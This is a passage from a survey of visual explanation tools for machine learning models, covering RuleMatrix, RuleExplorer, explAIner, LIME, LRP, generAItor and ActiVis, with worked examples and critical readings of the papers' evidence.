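Ming and colleagues first illustrate the display with an invented user, a medical student called Mary. She downloads a neural network trained to classify breast cell samples as benign or malignant, and a dataset of 699 samples, each scored from 1 to 10 on several properties of the cells. The network's accuracy is 97.3% on the training data and 97.1% on the test data.

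The program extracts 12 rules. Mary sees that rules 6 to 12 have little support and raises the support threshold to 0.014, which collapses all seven. Each of these rules would cover fewer than ten samples even if the training data included all 699. The first remaining rule outputs "malignant" if the marginal adhesion score is above 5, with a probability of 0.99 and a fidelity of 0.99. This fits what Mary has learned about cancer cells, which tend to lose their adhesion to one another. The third rule has the largest support and outputs "benign" if the score for bland chromatin, which describes the texture of the nucleus, is 1 or lower.

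Mary concludes from the third rule that checking the texture of the nucleus is a quick way to identify benign cells, but the rule doesn't justify this. It applies only to samples that the first two rules don't cover, so smooth chromatin doesn't guarantee a benign classification when the adhesion score is high. The rule also describes the network's outputs, so Mary would need the true labels to learn anything about cancer. The data flow and evidence boxes contain the information to correct both mistakes, but she doesn't use it in the scenario.

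### Finding difficult diabetes patients

In the second case, Ming and colleagues used RuleMatrix themselves to improve a network. The Pima dataset covers 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 to 81. Its features include age, plasma glucose, body mass index (BMI), and a score for family history of diabetes. Of the 576 women in the training set, 210 have diabetes, as do 58 of the 192 in the test set. Networks with two layers of 20 neurons averaged 72.4% accuracy on the test set over ten training runs, and the best reached 74.0%. The dataset is difficult, and predicting that every woman in the test set is free of diabetes would give an accuracy of 69.8%.

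The program extracted 22 rules from one of the networks. The first gave a high probability of diabetes to anyone with plasma glucose above 176. Rules 2 to 5 all predicted "healthy" with probabilities above 0.98. Their conditions lined up in the same columns, so Ming and colleagues could see from the common pattern that the network treated women under 32 with a BMI below 36.5 as unlikely to have diabetes.

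They then looked for women with diabetes whom the network had classified as healthy, since such errors can delay treatment. Following the pattern in rules 2 to 5, they filtered the training data to women over 32. They also removed those with glucose below 108 or above 137, most of whom the network classified correctly. Finally, they removed women with a BMI below 27, who rarely have diabetes, and women with a family history score above 1.18, who very often do. The error counts in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

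| Women shown | Number | Network's accuracy | Errors (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole training set | 576 | 79% | 121 |
| Over 32, glucose 108 to 137 | 74 | 62% | 28 |
| Also BMI of at least 27, family history score up to 1.18 | 62 | 56% | 27 |

The 62 women in the last group had no obvious sign of diabetes or of its absence. Many of the boxes for this group had the stripes that mark women with diabetes classified as healthy. The group made up 11% of the training set and accounted for about 22% of the errors, so the network made most of its mistakes on other women.

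Ming and colleagues then oversampled this group by adding 31 training rows drawn from it, and trained ten new networks with the same settings. The networks' mean accuracy on the test set was 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, and the best reached 78.6%.

The mean rose by 3.1 points, or about 6 of the 192 test patients. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the gain. The paper gives no spread for the original ten networks, but if it was also about 2.1 points, the gain is more than three times its standard error. However, all the networks were tested on the same 192 women, and a different test set could have given a different result. If a retrained network corrected 13 errors and made 7 new ones, its net gain would be 6, but 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

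More seriously, the paper reports no comparison with oversampling a random group. Adding 31 rows changes the size of the training set and possibly its balance of healthy and ill patients, and either change might affect accuracy even if the rows were chosen at random. Readers therefore can't tell whether finding the difficult group mattered. Ming and colleagues also report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the new networks missed fewer women with diabetes, which was the aim, or did better on women like the 62. They call the best new network significantly better than the best old one but report no statistical test, and choosing the best of ten scores on the same test set tends to overstate the accuracy of both.

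The case is better evidence that the display helps people find where a model performs poorly. The analysts used the rules to choose which features to filter and the support view to see the accuracy after each step. But they had designed the display themselves, and Ming and colleagues list the lack of validation with real domain experts as a limitation.

### Trees instead of lists

Both case studies used short rule lists and few features. RuleMatrix can display more than 100 rules and 30 features, but its developers had checked readability only up to 60 rules and 20 features. Filtering the rules helps only if the hidden ones don't matter.

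*Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents its system as a follow-up to RuleMatrix. The system trains a decision tree on the opaque model's outputs and draws the tree beside a table of rules with aligned columns. Each path through the tree gives a complete rule, so readers don't have to remember exclusions from earlier rules, as they would with a rule list. Clicking a node turns it into a leaf and hides everything below it, and a bar shows how much fidelity the smaller tree loses. Users can also set a fidelity with a slider, and the program prunes the tree to match.

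For a neural network trained on FICO credit data, a tree with 101 nodes had a fidelity of 94.2%, one with 203 nodes 97.7%, and one with 325 nodes 100%. A user who accepts a loss of about six points has less than a third as many nodes to read, although 101 is still a lot. The 100% may not hold on new data, because Di Castro and Bertini don't mention separate test data, and a deep enough tree can reproduce almost any labels it was trained on.

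Trees have their own drawback, since every rule must begin with the condition at the root. Yuan, Bertini and colleagues addressed this in SuRE. The system trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the opaque model's outputs and extracts the rules that meet the user's limits on length, coverage and fidelity. It then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered, and joins the chosen rules into one tree that can branch in many directions. By default, it divides each feature's values into low, medium and high. The display puts all conditions on the same feature in one column, as RuleMatrix does, and places each further condition in a rule one row lower.

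Yuan and colleagues watched seven practitioners from a banking company use SuRE to describe the behaviour of a loan classifier. The practitioners almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, even when longer rules were on the screen. By comparison, four features defined the group of 62 women in the diabetes case. The practitioners often wanted to change a threshold and see what happened, which SuRE didn't allow. Those who knew the domain mostly started from a hunch and checked it against the rules, while the others followed whatever stood out. The practitioners also switched between the tree and two text versions of the rules, which surprised Yuan and colleagues, who had included the text mainly to help people get used to the tree. The observations suggest that a display with many short rules may suit users better than one with a few long ones, though seven people and one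 dataset can't establish a limit on human reasoning.

### RuleExplorer and the rules of tree ensembles

*RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), whose team included Ming, kept the matrix but applied it to tree ensembles rather than neural networks. These models combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. In a random forest the trees vote, and in a boosted ensemble each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a rule, so RuleExplorer can show the model's own rules without a surrogate. But an ensemble may contain tens of thousands of rules, and no single rule decides an output, because every rule that fits a case contributes to it.

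RuleExplorer shows 80 rules at a time, chosen to reproduce the ensemble's outputs while including unusual rules, which can reveal flaws that a summary of common rules would not show. To find unusual rules, it converts each rule's conditions into numbers and fits a logistic regression that predicts the rule's class from them. A rule's anomaly score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the regression gives to the class the rule outputs. Suppose most rules about unemployed applicants with low incomes reject them. The regression might give approval a probability of 0.1 for such conditions, so a rule that approves these applicants would score 0.9.

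The program then measures how well a set of rules imitates the ensemble. For each training sample, the loss is

max(ξ − (a − b), 0),

where a is the score that the selected rules give to the ensemble's class, b is their highest score for any other class, and ξ is a required margin. The loss is zero when the selected rules favour the ensemble's class by at least ξ. RuleExplorer minimises the total loss while rewarding high anomaly scores, and limits the fidelity it gives up for this to 1%. Finding the exact best 80 rules would take too long. The program instead allows fractional selections, solves that easier problem by linear programming, and rounds the result.

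The program attaches each hidden rule to the most similar displayed one. A forest for the Wine Quality dataset had 28,116 rules, and each row represented about 350 of them. When the user selects rows, the program uses the same method to choose which of their attached rules to display, and shows these indented below. Users can also sort the rules by coverage, confidence or anomaly score, and group those with similar conditions on chosen features.

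Li and colleagues compared this selection with other methods on six datasets, with a random forest and a boosted ensemble for each. Every method had to produce 80 rules. The table gives each method's fidelity on test data as a percentage, averaged over five trials.

| Dataset (classes) | Forest: RuleExplorer | Forest: RuleMatrix | Boosted: RuleExplorer | Boosted: RuleMatrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
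| Credit Card (2) | 95.4 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Wine Quality (2) | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 80.7 |
| Crime (2) | 91.8 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| Abalone (4) | 83.9 | 82.4 | 89.7 | 82.7 |
| Obesity (7) | 85.6 | 77.2 | 94.7 | 83.9 |
| Dry Bean (7) | 97.4 | 97.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

RuleExplorer's lead over RuleMatrix in fidelity is less than three points in nine of the twelve comparisons, including one tie. On the Credit Card forest, the lead amounts to less than one applicant in a test set of about 173. It is large, at 7 to 11 points, only for three models with four or seven classes. RuleMatrix does well considering that it uses only the model's outputs. SuRE's rules had lower fidelity than RuleMatrix's in all twelve comparisons. RuleExplorer's rules also had higher average anomaly scores than RuleMatrix's in every case, as expected, because RuleExplorer selects rules with high scores.

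In a case study on credit card approval, a bank account manager and a data scientist examined a forest with 7,085 rules and an accuracy of 83.6%. The manager noticed a common rule with unusually low confidence. It covered applicants with no job, no income and a history of default who were labeled "approved" in the training data, although most similar applicants were labeled "rejected". Correcting these labels and retraining raised the accuracy to 86.2%.

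The manager then examined the anomalous rules. The highest-scoring one covered a single applicant, an 18-year-old who supposedly had ten years of work experience. The next rule approved people for reasons such as having a driver's licence, but nearly all of them had a clean record and some income, which the manager took to be the real reason for approval. The pair attributed 2 of the 20 most anomalous rules to wrong labels and 16 to such spurious associations. They corrected the labels, added generated training samples, and reached 88.6%.

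The total gain of 5 points is 25 of 500 test samples, more than the 6 patients in the Pima case. But roughly two thirds of the test samples were synthetic, and the same two people had labelled them. When the manager corrected the training labels, he brought them closer to the judgement that had also produced many of the test labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater consistency with one person's view of who deserves credit.

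In the other case study, a junior stock trader worked with an ensemble of 81,000 rules that predicted whether share prices would rise, fall or stay stable. The trader found, for example, that the model expected bank shares to rise because they had done so during the training period. The trader removed and added features over several rounds, and accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.2%. A simulated trading strategy based on the final model earned an excess return of 48.7% over three months. Li and colleagues report no such simulation for the original model, so the return can't be credited to the display. The trader also used the test data to judge which changes helped, so the final accuracy is somewhat optimistic.

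Li and colleagues interviewed six experts about RuleExplorer, and all were positive about it. The data scientist liked that it pointed out unusual rules, which RuleMatrix does not do. Three of the experts had not taken part in the case studies and needed 5 to 15 minutes to get familiar with the tool and carry out an analysis. No experiment had people do the same task with both RuleExplorer and RuleMatrix. Selecting the rules took about a minute for the credit model and three to four hours for the stock model, and each correction required retraining the model and reloading it.

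### Counting rules and weighing them

Recent work has continued to study tree ensembles. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) groups similar trees and assigns every rule in a group to the closest rule of one representative tree, so the display can summarise the rules without discarding any. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) presents a method that helps analysts find rules that contradict each other or make no sense in the domain. Even an accurate model can contain such rules. The paper applies the method to a classifier of ship movements and a model for predicting COVID-19.

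*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with feature attributions for the same random forest. Its display divides each feature into ranges of values. The colour of a range shows its average attribution, and a square shows how many rules use it. The two measures can conflict. In a model for classifying weather data, the minimum height of a cloud event appeared in many rules for all three classes, yet its attributions were close to zero. A condition deep inside a tree may affect only a handful of cases but adds as much to the rule count as one that affects hundreds.

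In RuleMatrix, a bar under each feature's name shows how often the rules use that feature. The order of the columns is a better guide to importance than the bar, because RuleMatrix sorts the features by the number of cases they helped to classify.

Three specialists tried XALIGN on the weather model. All three agreed that they could identify the features behind the predictions, but only one agreed that they understood why the model made a prediction, and the other two were unsure. The weather data expert, who knew less about explanation methods than the other two, had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions. Ming and colleagues chose rules with domain experts in mind, but XALIGN shows counts of rules rather than rules that a person can read from start to finish.

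## How explAIner combines explanation methods in one workflow

explAIner combines more explanation methods than RuleMatrix, which uses one, or XALIGN, which uses two. Spinner and colleagues reviewed 21 methods and built most of them into the tool. They had found that people who develop or apply models usually know about such methods but have little experience using them, partly because many exist only as separate prototypes. Earlier toolboxes such as iNNvestigate and DeepExplain collected several methods for scoring input features but didn't help users act on the results.

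The name explAIner refers both to a framework that describes how a tool of this kind could work and to a TensorBoard plugin. The plugin implements part of the framework but leaves out much of it.

### Model states, transitions and explainers

The framework starts from the model state, one configuration of a trained model, including its weights and parameters. Any operation that changes a state is a transition function, written f: MSₓ → MSᵧ. Ming and colleagues made such a transition in the diabetes case when they added 31 rows to the training data and retrained their network. Refining a model means searching the possible states for one that does the task better.

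In 2019, Spinner and colleagues treated a change of architecture, such as an added layer, as a switch to a different model with its own space of states. Spinner's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging*, counts the architecture as part of the state, so adding a layer is also a transition between states of the same model. The later definition suits explAIner better because the main example of the system's advice is to change the architecture.

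An explainer is a module that takes one or more model states and returns either an explanation or a transition function, meaning a proposed change to the model. The framework describes each explainer by five properties:

| Property | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Number of model states | One (single-model) or several (multi-model) |
| Parts of the state it uses | The inputs, the model itself, the outputs, or a combination |
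| Level | Local (one sample or a subset of the data) or global (all possible inputs and outputs) |
| Abstraction | Low (part of the model, such as one layer) or high (the whole model) |
| Dependency | Whether it needs data, a certain type of model, or a certain domain such as images |

Level and abstraction are easy to confuse. A heatmap that explains why a network classified an image as a 7 is local in level because it covers one image, but high in abstraction because it concerns the output of the whole network.

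Spinner and colleagues classified their 21 methods by level, abstraction and dependency. Fifteen are purely local, and the few global ones describe only parts of a model. Unlike a RuleMatrix rule list, none of them describes the behaviour of a whole model over all inputs. The framework could include such a method because it allows surrogate models as explanations, and the paper's supplement lists RuleMatrix among the systems that support understanding, diagnosis and reporting. But a user of explAIner who wants an overall picture has to assemble it from single predictions.

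An analysis can chain several explainers. In one illustration from the paper, explainer A visualises model state 1, and explainer B proposes a change that leads to state 2. Explainer C compares the two states, and explainer D uses the comparison to propose another change. A last explainer reports on the final state. Different users would spend their time on different parts of the chain. Developers would mostly alternate between diagnosis and refinement, while novices would explore how the model works and might never change it.

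### Eight mechanisms around the explainers

The framework also includes eight mechanisms that monitor and guide the whole analysis:

| Mechanism | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Model quality monitoring | Track measures such as accuracy, bias and uncertainty from one state to the next |
| Data shift scoring | Detect when the data have changed, to help decide when to retrain |
| Search space exploration | Try out possible changes and show the results before the user commits to one |
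| Comparative analytics | Compare model states and choose between them |
| XAI strategies | Arrange explanations in an order that suits the user, and check that the user has understood them |
| Provenance tracking | Record the user's steps and decisions |
| Reporting and trust building | Justify decisions to other people and help them trust the model to the right degree |
| Knowledge generation | Let users learn about the model, and let the model learn from users |

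Provenance tracking matters because an analyst makes many small choices. With 15 methods and 20 misclassified images, there are 300 heatmaps to look at, and a few will probably seem to support almost any theory about the network. Without a record of the whole search, someone who sees only the three best heatmaps can't tell how many others the analyst looked at.

### From a click to an explanation card

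The plugin adds four views to TensorBoard, which many developers already used.

- **Understanding** shows the network as a graph of its operations. Hovering over a node brings up a short description, and clicking on it opens an article that the team compiled from wikis, blogs and papers.
- **Diagnosis** places a toolbox of explainers beside the graph, ordered from high to low abstraction. It highlights the nodes to which an explainer applies, and nodes that differ strongly from others of the same type.
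- **Refinement** lists recommended changes, with a text on how each one works and why it appears.
- **Reporting** lets the user arrange, annotate and export the findings.

Before any of this works, the developer has to add explAIner's logging function to the Python code that trains the network. During training, the function saves the graph, summaries of the values at each node, and the model itself. Suppose the user then wants to know why the network read a certain image as a 7:

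1. The user clicks on LIME in the toolbox and selects the image.
2. The plugin sends the image to the model backend, a server outside TensorBoard that loads the saved network from a file.
3. The backend runs LIME and returns the prediction and the explanation.
4. A card with both appears over the graph. A second card beneath it describes how LIME works and how to interpret the output.
5. If the result seems important, the user saves the card to the provenance bar.

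Low-abstraction explainers use summaries saved during training, so the user doesn't have to choose an image and the network doesn't run again. When the user selects a node, such as the weights of one layer, the plugin sends the identifiers of the node and the explainer to TensorBoard's own backend. The backend returns the saved summaries, and the browser draws them. Saving summaries instead of raw values keeps the log files about as small as ordinary TensorBoard logs. However, a new explainer that needs a different summary can't use old logs, so the developer may have to train the network again.

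The provenance bar stays on screen in all four views and keeps its cards when the user switches to another model. In the reporting view, the user arranges these cards into an account of the analysis, for instance to justify a change to colleagues. Spinner and colleagues considered recording every step automatically but left the choice to the user, so that the bar would contain only important findings. This makes the report readable, but it doesn't solve the problem of the 300 heatmaps, because the bar omits whatever the user didn't save. The cards also seem to have been fixed records, since one of the nine people who tested the system asked for a way to rerun the saved explainers on a new model.

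### LIME: altering the input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a local surrogate from altered copies of one input. If the input is an image, LIME divides it into super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out and records the network's output for each copy.

Let x be the original image, z an altered copy, and z′ a list with a 1 for each patch that is visible in the copy and a 0 for each grey one. LIME fits a linear model g that predicts the network's output f(z) from z′. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

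Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

D measures how far a copy is from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Copies that resemble the original therefore get more weight.

An invented example is a handwritten 7 with only two patches, the horizontal bar at the top and the slanted stem, and a σ that halves the weight with each grey patch.

| Bar | Stem | Network's probability of "7" | Weight | Linear model's estimate |
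| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The best fit is g = 0.08 + 0.55 · bar + 0.25 · stem, so the bar counts about twice as much as the stem. The bar's coefficient, 0.55, is a weighted average. Revealing the bar raises the network's output by 0.60 when the stem is visible and by 0.45 when the stem is grey, and the case with the visible stem has twice the weight.

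A real image has many more patches, so LIME limits the explanation to a fixed number of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for photographs. LIME picks these with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes, which would be a long wait for an explanation card in explAIner.

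Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME to explain a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy score did not reveal.

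Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two reasons LIME can miss things. First, patches may not be able to express the feature a classifier uses, such as the sepia tint that makes it label photographs "retro". Second, the network may be too non-linear near the image for a linear model to fit it well. Suppose the network in the example outputs 0.90 when both patches are visible and 0.10 otherwise, because it needs the bar and the stem together. The best linear model then gives each patch a coefficient of 0.53 and estimates 0.28 for an image with only the bar, nearly three times the true output. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

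Because the copies are random, two runs can also score the same patches differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing up the output

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses the network's weights and activations without changing the image. LRP starts with the output score for one class and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, called its relevance.

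If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, neuron i in the layer below receives

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ the weight on its connection to k. The sum in the denominator covers all neurons that feed k. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it receives from them.

A tiny network shows the arithmetic. Its two inputs, the bar and the stem of the 7, both have the value 1. They feed two hidden neurons, A and B, which pass on positive sums unchanged and turn negative sums into 0. The forward pass works like this:

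| Neuron | From the bar | From the stem | Activation | Weight to the output | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The output score for "7" is 8 + 1 = 9. LRP then works backwards from this score, assigning a relevance of 8 to A and 1 to B. The bar contributed three quarters of A's sum, so it gets 6 of A's 8, and the stem gets 2. The bar contributed −1 to B's sum of 2, so it gets −0.5 from B, and the stem gets 1.5. The final relevances are 5.5 for the bar and 3.5 for the stem.

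These add up to 9, the output score. Bach and colleagues make this conservation of relevance a defining condition of the method. Positive values are evidence for the class, and negative values are evidence against it.

Removing the stem would lower the score by 3, even though its relevance is 3.5. Without the stem, A would have an activation of 3 and contribute 6, while B's sum would be −1, so B would output 0. The score would fall from 9 to 6. LRP divides up the score the network gave, while LIME estimates how the score changes when parts of the image are removed.

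The rule also produces very large shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, the sum is 0.1 and the shares are 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.4, the shares shrink to 6 and −5.8, but they add up to only 0.2, so 80% of the relevance is lost. Another version of the rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, which keeps the shares bounded without this loss. Users of a heatmap should know which version produced it, because different versions can produce different heatmaps.

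LRP gives separate results for each class, which helps with digits that share a shape. Bach and colleagues applied it to a network that read handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. For an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit counted as evidence for both "2" and "6". The arc at the top, which a 6 doesn't have, counted so strongly against "6" that the total score for "6" was negative. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text, where relevance scores show which parts of a document count for or against a topic.

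In explAIner, clicking on either method produces a similar card with a prediction and a highlighted image. The cards are for different questions, and their results can conflict even when both calculations are correct. The description on the second card is therefore important, although it explains only how the method works in general. Spinner and colleagues proposed also showing how the method arrived at each result, for example by displaying the relevances in every layer for LRP.

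### Explainers for parts of a network

LIME and LRP start from a prediction. Other explainers in the toolbox inspect the network itself and don't need an input. One of these is DeadWeight, a global, low-abstraction explainer that Spinner and colleagues wrote for explAIner.

A dead weight contributes practically nothing, typically because it is close to zero. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, a weight of 2 adds 1.6 to the next neuron's sum, while a weight of 0.001 adds 0.0008. A layer full of dead weights may be larger than the task requires, and the developer can try a smaller one to save memory and computing time. LIME and LRP can't reveal dead weights, because their heatmaps only show which pixels mattered in one image.

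However, DeadWeight alone can't show whether a layer can be made smaller. A small weight can matter a great deal if its input has large values, as with the cholesterol values in different units. A developer who wants to shrink the layer still has to retrain the network and check its accuracy.

HistoTrend, another of the team's own explainers, shows how the values of one variable, such as a layer's weights, are distributed at successive points in training. A developer can use it to see whether a layer is still learning. Novices will probably get less out of it because they need to know what a healthy distribution looks like.

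### A misread seven

Spinner and colleagues illustrate the whole workflow with a network that misclassifies a handwritten 7. The user first applies Saliency, a gradient method for scoring pixels, and then LRP. Each explanation becomes a card in the provenance bar. The refinement view then recommends convolutional layers. After the change, the network classifies the 7 correctly, and new LRP and Saliency cards show what Spinner and colleagues call a correct focus on the relevant features. The bar now holds five cards, which record the analysis from the misclassification to the fix.

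The advice makes sense for images. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. Bach and colleagues' digit network had 784 pixels and 400 neurons in its first hidden layer, so that layer needed 313,600 weights. It has to learn separately for each row of pixels that a horizontal bar matters. A convolutional layer moves one small filter, for example with 3 × 3 weights, across the whole image, so it can detect the same bar wherever it appears.

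But the recommendation comes from rules of thumb that take into account the network's architecture, the user's apparent task, and earlier findings, not from the heatmaps alone. An experienced developer would recommend convolutional layers for almost any fully connected network that processes images, without looking at a heatmap. The two methods help the user see what is wrong with this prediction, but the example doesn't show that they were needed to find the fix.

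explAIner displays a recommended change with an explanation and links, but the developer has to make the change by editing the Python code, training a new network and loading it into TensorBoard. In the framework's terms, the system describes a transition function but doesn't execute it.

One image is very little evidence that the new network is better. A retrained network might read this 7 correctly by chance and misread others, so the developer would need to compare both networks' accuracy on a test set. The improved heatmaps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the person judging them already knows that the bar of a 7 should matter. A separate problem is that such heatmaps may not reflect the network's computation at all.

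### What the system left out

The plugin implements two of the eight mechanisms, provenance tracking and reporting, fairly directly and covers some others in part. The highlighted nodes and descriptive cards guide the user, as the XAI strategies are meant to, but the system doesn't check whether the user understands an explanation. Users can place cards from different models side by side in a report, but the plugin has no dedicated view for comparing two models.

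Spinner and colleagues left two features for future versions, data shift scoring and the exploration of possible changes. With the latter, the tool could have trained the convolutional network in the background and shown its accuracy before the user decided. They also hadn't built explainers for the training data, such as one that reports whether the classes are balanced. This gap is significant because a developer couldn't learn from a heatmap of one image or a list of dead weights that the training set contains very few sevens.

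Some of these limits came from TensorBoard. Building on it saved the team much work and made explAIner available in a tool developers already used. But TensorBoard keeps each plugin in a separate tab with its own data, so the team had to modify TensorBoard itself to add the shared provenance bar. TensorBoard also only displays models, so developers have to build and train them elsewhere. Spinner and colleagues concluded that a system for the full cycle of explanation and refinement would need a more specialised architecture.

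### From explAIner to iNNspector and generAItor

Five years later, Spinner wrote that explanation methods "remain underutilized" because developers can't easily reach them in their normal workflow. explAIner was meant to solve this problem. Of the three developers Spinner interviewed, only one debugged models systematically, and only occasionally. The others mostly relied on trial and error or switched to a new architecture, and sometimes applied a local explanation method to a single sample. Spinner also asked about GANs, networks that generate data such as images from a list of random numbers. When asked whether they would examine single neurons to decide how long the list should be, one developer preferred a rule of thumb: "in a GAN, always use 100." Three interviews are too few to establish how common such habits are.

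Spinner thinks easier access wouldn't be enough, because methods such as LIME and LRP have two limits for developers. First, they explain only inputs that someone thinks to test. Tesla's driver-assistance system once mistook the moon for a traffic light, and neither method could have revealed the problem in advance unless the test images included the moon. Second, the methods don't connect an error to its cause in the architecture. In the case of the 7, heuristics were needed to make that connection.

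iNNspector, which Spinner developed with Daniel Fürst and Mennatallah El-Assady, approaches the problem from the network's side. It saves the data that arise during an experiment, including the architecture, performance measures, weights, and activations for selected samples. The user can move between three levels: a tree of all the models, in which each new version branches off from the one it came from; the architecture of a single model; and individual neurons and weights. At each level, the user applies a tool to a part of the display, and a chart of the corresponding data opens.

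This might have helped a developer who spent hours finding a mistake in their variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. These numbers should follow a bell curve, but the developer had put an activation function in the wrong place, which distorted the curve. The program ran without an error message but produced poor reconstructions. In iNNspector, the developer could have opened a chart of the compressed numbers next to the architecture and seen both the distorted curve and the misplaced function. LIME would have been little use, since the fault didn't lie in how the network treated any particular input.

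iNNspector also supplies the comparison of models that explAIner lacked, and it drops the division into separate views for understanding, diagnosis and refinement, because explAIner's testers often wanted to merge the first two. Three of the four people who tried iNNspector expected to use it in their own work. Spinner planned to connect it to explAIner's backend, so that LIME and LRP would become tools in the new system. A developer could then start from a heatmap of a misread digit and go on to inspect the layers behind it.

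Advice on architecture is less useful for large language models, because nearly all of them are transformers. Spinner argues that the training data and how a model produces its output now matter more. generAItor, the third system in the dissertation, therefore displays the alternatives that a language model evaluated while generating a text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) Beam search uses these probabilities to look for a likely text. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one word, and again keeps only the most probable. Suppose it keeps two, and the prompt is "The nurse said that". In this invented example, the model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.3, so both survive. The next word could be "was" or "had":

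| Continuation | Probability | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| she was | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Yes |
| he was | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Yes |
| she had | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | No |
| he had | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | No |

generAItor draws the beam search as a tree with the probabilities on its branches, so the user can see that "he was" was nearly chosen. An ordinary interface would print only the winning text. Replacing "nurse" with "doctor" and comparing the two trees is a simple test for gender bias, and Spinner's case study used the system for comparisons of this kind. However, chatbots usually pick each word at random according to its probability instead of using beam search, so the tree doesn't show how a chatbot arrived at a particular answer.

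generAItor goes further towards refinement than explAIner did. The user can edit the text in the tree and then fine-tune the model on the edited version, which means training it a little more on that text. The system thus carries out a transition to a new model state, though the user still decides what to change. Spinner's conclusion names this as unfinished business for all three systems: they help people observe a model's behaviour, but they don't yet propose improvements based on what the user has found.

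*Beyond One Output* (2026), which cites generAItor, covers displays that compare whole distributions of texts from a language model, whereas generAItor shows the alternatives within a single search. Members of Spinner's group have meanwhile turned to AI agents that take part in the analysis. *MIVAIS* (2026), a study environment for visual analytics with several such agents, cites two of their projects. One is a design space for agents that share the initiative with a human analyst, and the other is the Visual Analytics Context Protocol, whose team includes Spinner and El-Assady.

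## Displays of neuron activity in image and recurrent networks

Some systems display the activations inside a network so that a developer can see which neurons respond to which inputs. RuleMatrix does not use these activations, and LIME and LRP explain one prediction by scoring the parts of its input. The main difficulty in displaying activations is their number. A layer of 100 neurons outputs 100 numbers per input, so a dataset of 5,500 short questions yields 550,000 numbers from that layer alone. Activations are also hard to interpret individually, because a value of 0.7 is informative only when compared with the same neuron's activations for other inputs.

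A display therefore has to drop most of the numbers or combine them, and the information lost determines which mistakes its users can make. A display can average the numbers over groups of inputs, pick out the neurons active in one passage, count the strongest neurons across a whole class, or reduce each input's activations to a point on a flat map.

### ActiVis: averages over groups of inputs

Facebook's engineers often wanted to compare how a network responds to different kinds of input. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *ActiVis*, let them define the kinds themselves, for example all questions that contain "where". The system takes a trained classifier, a dataset and these subsets. For each subset G, it computes the average activation of every neuron k in a chosen layer:

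āₖ(G) = (1/|G|) · Σ aₖ(x), summed over all x in G.

The table has a column for each neuron and a row for each subset, and darker circles mean stronger activation. The user can also add single inputs as rows. Sorting the columns by the row for questions about places, for instance, puts the neurons that respond most to those questions first. If the row for a misclassified question about a place is very different from the subset's row, the user can see which neurons differ.

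A data scientist at Facebook tried ActiVis on her own text classifier. She found neurons that did not activate at all and texts with very different content but similar activations. She decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues do not report whether the new model was better.

An average hides differences within a group. The paper illustrates ActiVis with an invented user, Susan, whose network often mistakes numerical questions, such as one about the diameter of a golf ball, for requests for a description. She creates a subset of all questions that begin with "What is" and sees no clear pattern in its row. This suggests to her that the network has not learned to tell the intents apart, but the row could look the same if it had. The activations below are invented, and each network receives equal numbers of both kinds of question.

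| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1, numerical questions | 1.0 | 0.0 |
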